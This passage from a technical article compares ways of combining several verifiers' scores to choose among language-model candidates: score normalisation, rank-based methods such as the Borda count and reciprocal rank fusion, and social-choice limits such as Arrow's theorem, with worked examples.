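Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(s − s_ref) is the probability that a response beats the reference. If the judgments of different properties are independent given the prompt and response, the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on every property. Suppose one response has a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has chances of 45 and 99 percent. Adding the log-odds, s − s_ref, gives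 about 4.39 for both responses. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so adding their logarithms ranks the first response higher.

The reference also sets the standard for a good response. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores. Above the reference, u quickly levels off, so further gains on a property that is already good raise u only slightly.

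This method removes offsets but still requires score gaps to be close to log-odds, since multiplying a verifier's scores by 20 changes every σ(s − s_ref). The independence assumption is also less plausible for several verifiers that all judge correctness. If two of them make the same mistake, multiplying their probabilities counts it twice.

### Normalising scores within a problem

To remove both the offset and the unit, a developer can rescale each verifier's scores using only its scores for the current problem. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, study two standard ways of doing this for search engines, where the candidates are documents and a problem is a query. One is min-max scaling, the rescaling described earlier that turns the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1. The other is

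z-score = (s − average) / standard deviation

Verifier 1's scores average 3.75 with a standard deviation of about 18.5, so A's z-score is 1.42 and B's is 0.34. Verifier 2's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.31, and its z-scores are −1.04 for A and 1.53 for B. The z-scores from all three verifiers add up to −0.41 for A and 3.17 for B, so B wins. The min-max totals also favour B, with 1.14 for A and 2.60 for B.

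For a single problem, summing z-scores or min-max scores ranks candidates as a weighted sum of raw scores would, because the subtracted term is the same for every candidate. Each verifier's weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of its scores for z-scores, or by their range for min-max scores. Bruch and colleagues use this to prove that, for any one query, the weights in a sum of min-max scores can be changed so that it ranks the documents exactly as a sum of z-scores does. The choice between the two methods therefore matters less than the decision to normalise, although one set of weights may not work for every query.

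Normalising within a problem also removes real differences in confidence. If a verifier scores three candidates 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, its z-scores are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for scores of 5, 0 and −5. Differences that are probably noise then count as much as another verifier's clear judgment. If all the scores are equal, both formulas divide by zero, and the system should leave that verifier out for that problem.

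Using a single scale for each verifier avoids this. The developer subtracts the verifier's average score for the problem, then divides by a temperature fitted on labelled pairs from many problems. Subtracting the average still cancels the problem's offset, and using the same temperature for every problem keeps small gaps between scores small.

### Using only the ranks

Ranking keeps only the order of the scores. A candidate's rank from one verifier is 1 plus the number of candidates that the verifier scores higher. The Borda count, a voting rule, adds up each candidate's ranks across verifiers and picks the candidate with the lowest total, or equivalently the lowest mean rank. For example, if verifier 1 ranks four candidates A, B, C, D from best to worst, verifier 2 ranks them B, C, D, A, and verifier 3 ranks them B, C, A, D, then the rank sums are 8 for A, 4 for B, 7 for C and 11 for D,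 so B wins.

A candidate's Borda count is also its number of head-to-head wins. With three rivals and three verifiers, each candidate has nine comparisons, of which B wins eight, C five, A four and D one. Tied candidates should each get the average of the ranks they occupy. This matters for judges that use few distinct scores, such as GPT-5 in Landesberg's main experiment, because breaking ties by the order in which candidates appear would add arbitrary votes.

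Pairwise training is related to the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised case where preference shares are known and each response has its own adjustable score, the best Bradley-Terry scores rank a prompt's responses by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. Averaging ranks over verifiers therefore combines the verifiers' preferences in much the same way that pairwise training combines people's. Both methods favour candidates that are broadly acceptable over those that divide opinion.

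Reciprocal rank fusion gives more weight to the top places. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced it to merge the results of several search engines. It scores each document by

Σ 1 / (k + rank), summed over the rankings,

and sorts the documents by this total. They set k to 60 after pilot tests, in which the exact value made little difference. In the example, A gets 1/61 + 1/64 + 1/63, or about 0.0479, B gets 0.0489, C 0.0481 and D 0.0471. The order is the same as with rank sums.

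With few candidates, the usual k = 60 makes reciprocal rank fusion almost identical to the Borda count. With eight candidates, moving from second place to first adds only 1.2 times as much to a candidate's score as moving from eighth to seventh. In a list of 1,000 documents, moving from second to first adds about 300 times as much as moving from last to second last. A developer who wants first places to count for more in best-of-8 needs a much smaller k. At k = 0, moving from second to first adds 28 times as much as moving from eighth to seventh. In the three-verifier example, any k below 2 puts A ahead of C because of A's single first place, though B still wins.

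Both methods are positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each rank. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, the choice of points doesn't affect the expected order, as long as a higher place never earns fewer points. With only a few verifiers, however, chance can easily outweigh a small difference in expected points. In the paper's analysis, which assumes independent rankings, reliably detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many rankings.

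Weighted ranks let some verifiers count for more by multiplying each rank by the verifier's weight before adding the ranks. If verifiers 2 and 3 have a weight of 1, A overtakes B only when verifier 1 has a weight above 5. The weights may come from labelled problems or from patterns of agreement among the verifiers. Weaver, from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), is a weighted ensemble of reward models and language-model judges, and *FUSE* (2026) combines verifiers without labelled data.

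The rules differ in which changes to a verifier's scores they ignore. The table covers changes to one verifier's scores for one problem, with the other verifiers' scores and all weights held fixed.

| Combination rule | Changes that never affect the winner | Changes that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Minimum or median | None in general | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
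| Sum of log σ(s − s_ref) | Adding a constant to the candidates' scores and the reference score | Multiplying by a positive number |
| Sum of z-scores or min-max scores | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number | Applying an increasing function that bends the scale, such as σ |
| Mean rank, reciprocal rank fusion or weighted ranks | Applying any strictly increasing function | Changing the order of candidates |

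Applying the same strictly increasing function to every verifier's scores doesn't change the ranking of answers by their minimum score, or by their median score when the number of verifiers is odd.

### Which sums are meaningful

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to combine people's utilities into a judgment about society. Amartya Sen classified the rules for doing this according to which comparisons between people they require. Here, each verifier corresponds to a person, and each candidate answer to a possible outcome for society.

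Adding verifiers' scores requires comparable units but not comparable levels. If candidate A leads on one verifier and candidate B leads on another, the sum can compare the two leads as long as they are in the same unit, whatever the verifiers' offsets. Taking the minimum also requires comparable levels, because it depends on which verifier gives a candidate its lowest score. Raw scores from separately trained pairwise verifiers are not guaranteed to have comparable units or levels. Fitting a temperature for each verifier makes the units comparable on average, which justifies a weighted or unweighted sum but not a minimum.

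If neither units nor levels are comparable, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a rule has to turn every possible set of verifier rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every verifier ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each verifier orders A and B, and not on where it places other candidates.
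- No single verifier decides the overall order whatever the others do.

The second condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count and reciprocal rank fusion both violate it. Sen showed that the theorem still holds when the size of each person's gaps is known, if the units can't be compared between people. Z-scores violate independence too, because a new candidate changes the average and standard deviation used to rescale all the others.

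According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics argue that requiring all of Arrow's conditions at once is unreasonable. For verifiers, non-dictatorship is the easiest condition to give up. A dictator is objectionable in a society, but a developer who knows that one verifier is much better than the rest can use that one alone. Without that knowledge, a developer who combines rankings usually gives up independence.

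### What ranks lose

Giving up independence means that adding irrelevant candidates can change the winner. Suppose two of three verifiers rank A above B, so the rank sums are 4 for A and 5 for B, and A wins. Then suppose we add C and D, two slightly worse versions of B. The first two verifiers rank the four candidates A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, C, D, A. The rank sums are now 6 for A and 5 for B, so B wins, even though each verifier still ranks A and B in the same order relative to each other.

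This is likely to happen with sampled candidates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that a language model's responses often cluster around a few answers, with many variants differing only in wording. The number of variants then affects a Borda count, even though that number reflects how the responses were generated. Reciprocal rank fusion also switches to B in this example with k = 60, but it keeps A with k = 0 because A has two first places. A majority vote on each pair also keeps A, since two of the three verifiers prefer A to every rival, but majorities can form cycles with no overall winner.

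A different weakness of min-max scores is that one very bad candidate can nearly remove a verifier's influence on the choice between good ones. Suppose verifier 1 scores A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and verifier 2 scores them at 1, 2 and 0. A wins with a min-max total of 1.50 to B's 1.33. Adding a fourth candidate that scores −27 on verifier 1 and 0.5 on verifier 2 increases verifier 1's range from 3 to 30. The gap between A and B in verifier 1's min-max scores shrinks from 0.67 to 0.07, and B wins by 1.93 to 1.50.

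Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a near-tie still counts as a full rank. Suppose verifier 1 scores A above B by 4, while verifiers 2 and 3 each score B above A by 0.05. B wins on ranks by two votes to one. If all the gaps are accurate log-odds and the verifiers' errors are independent, the combined evidence favours A by 4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 3.9, or odds of about 49 to 1.

Bruch and colleagues found that the gaps between scores, which ranking discards, matter in text search. They merged a keyword search with a search based on neural embeddings, using either reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60 or a weighted sum of normalised scores. They measured ranking quality by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit to relevant documents near the top. The weighted sum did better on all nine data sets, by 0.015 to 0.032. The comparison favoured the weighted sum, because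 they had tuned its weight on three of the data sets. When they tuned reciprocal rank fusion too, with a different k for each search method, it came within 0.003 to 0.014 of the weighted sum on those three. But on two of the other six, it did much worse than with k = 60, falling from 0.675 to 0.621 on one and from 0.721 to 0.649 on the other.

A further test put some of the gap information back into the ranks by replacing the count of 1 for each higher-scoring document with σ(β × gap), where β is a positive number. This soft count is close to 1 for a document that is far ahead and close to one half for a near-tie. With k = 60, it raised NDCG on all nine data sets, by 0.002 to 0.020, but with k = 5 it lowered NDCG slightly on three of them.

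If a pairwise verifier's gaps are log-odds, the soft-rank count with β = 1 is the expected number of comparisons that a candidate would lose. In the example with gaps of 4, 0.05 and 0.05, A has 1.96 expected wins across the three verifiers and B has 1.04, so A ranks first. Offsets still cancel, but units matter again, so each verifier needs a fitted temperature.

Giving weak verifiers an equal vote can hurt selection more than losing the score gaps does. Suppose one verifier orders 90 percent of pairs correctly and two others order 55 percent correctly, with independent errors. Their majority is right on only 75 percent of pairs, so adding the weak verifiers makes selection much worse. When errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds of its being right, which is 2.20 for the strong verifier and 0.20 for each weak one. With these weights, the strong verifier always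 outvotes the other two. Verifiers that share errors need less combined weight than this formula gives them, because several copies of one verifier provide no more evidence than one.

In return, ranks limit the damage that a badly scaled or faulty verifier can do. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) show this in *What are the best systems?* for benchmarks that rank language systems by their average score over many tasks. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of systems on some tasks. The ranking by average score was badly wrong once two to five tasks were corrupted, depending on how much the systems differed. A two-stage Borda count, applied first within tasks and then across them, was equally wrong only once ten or eleven were corrupted.

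Results on real data don't show that ranks are better than scores in general. Cormack and colleagues compared reciprocal rank fusion with CombMNZ, a method that uses raw scores, on search results submitted to TREC, a series of public evaluations. Reciprocal rank fusion did better on three of the four collections. On a further data set, CombMNZ was slightly ahead, by a margin that could be due to chance. Cormack and colleagues suggest that CombMNZ's results vary more because some systems' scores happen to be easier to combine than others.

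In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) had a language model respond to each question eight times, each time listing possible answers from most to least likely. For a small Llama model, average accuracy over six tasks was 62.5 percent with an ordinary majority vote, 64.7 percent with a Borda count of the rankings, and 65.8 percent when each answer was scored by its average 1/rank. The lower places in the rankings therefore contained useful information. But all eight rankings came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods combine verifiers with different units and accuracies.

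The choice of method depends mostly on what labels are available. Bruch and colleagues needed less than 5 percent of the training queries to find a good weight for their sum of two normalised scores, so a developer with even a modest number of labelled problems should compare a weighted sum of scores with a combination of ranks. Combining ranks is a reasonable default when there are no labels and the verifiers are about equally accurate.

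### Ranks give no common level

None of these methods makes results comparable across problems. Suppose three verifiers score eight correct candidates for one problem and eight incorrect candidates for another. If all three rank the same candidate first within each problem, both winners have a rank sum of 3, the lowest possible, even though one is correct and the other is wrong.

Normalised scores have the same limit, because each verifier's z-scores average zero and its highest min-max score is 1 on every problem where the scores aren't all equal. A system therefore can't use a threshold on any of these combined scores to decide when to reject all the candidates.

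Agreement between verifiers doesn't show how good the candidates are overall either. The verifiers may rank different candidates first whether all eight are equally wrong or equally right. If three verifiers each picked their top candidate at random, all three would agree on one problem in 64. Agreement shows that the verifiers detect a difference between candidates, but it may be a difference between two wrong answers.

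If we pool candidates from several problems and select them by rank, we take about the same number from each problem. In the earlier example, nine of the easy problem's ten candidates are correct, but only one of the hard problem's ten is. Even if the verifiers rank both sets perfectly, when we keep the ten best-ranked candidates we take five from each problem, and only six of those ten are correct, although the pool contains ten correct candidates.

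Converting scores to ranks also removes any useful information in the levels of the original scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found such information in released reward models, so ranks are not necessarily safer than raw scores for filtering a pool.

A system can still choose a candidate by rank and then decide whether to return it using a separate score from a verifier trained on single-candidate labels. The developer should set the score threshold using candidates that the rank ensemble has chosen, because a wrong answer that several verifiers rank first may also get a high score from this verifier.
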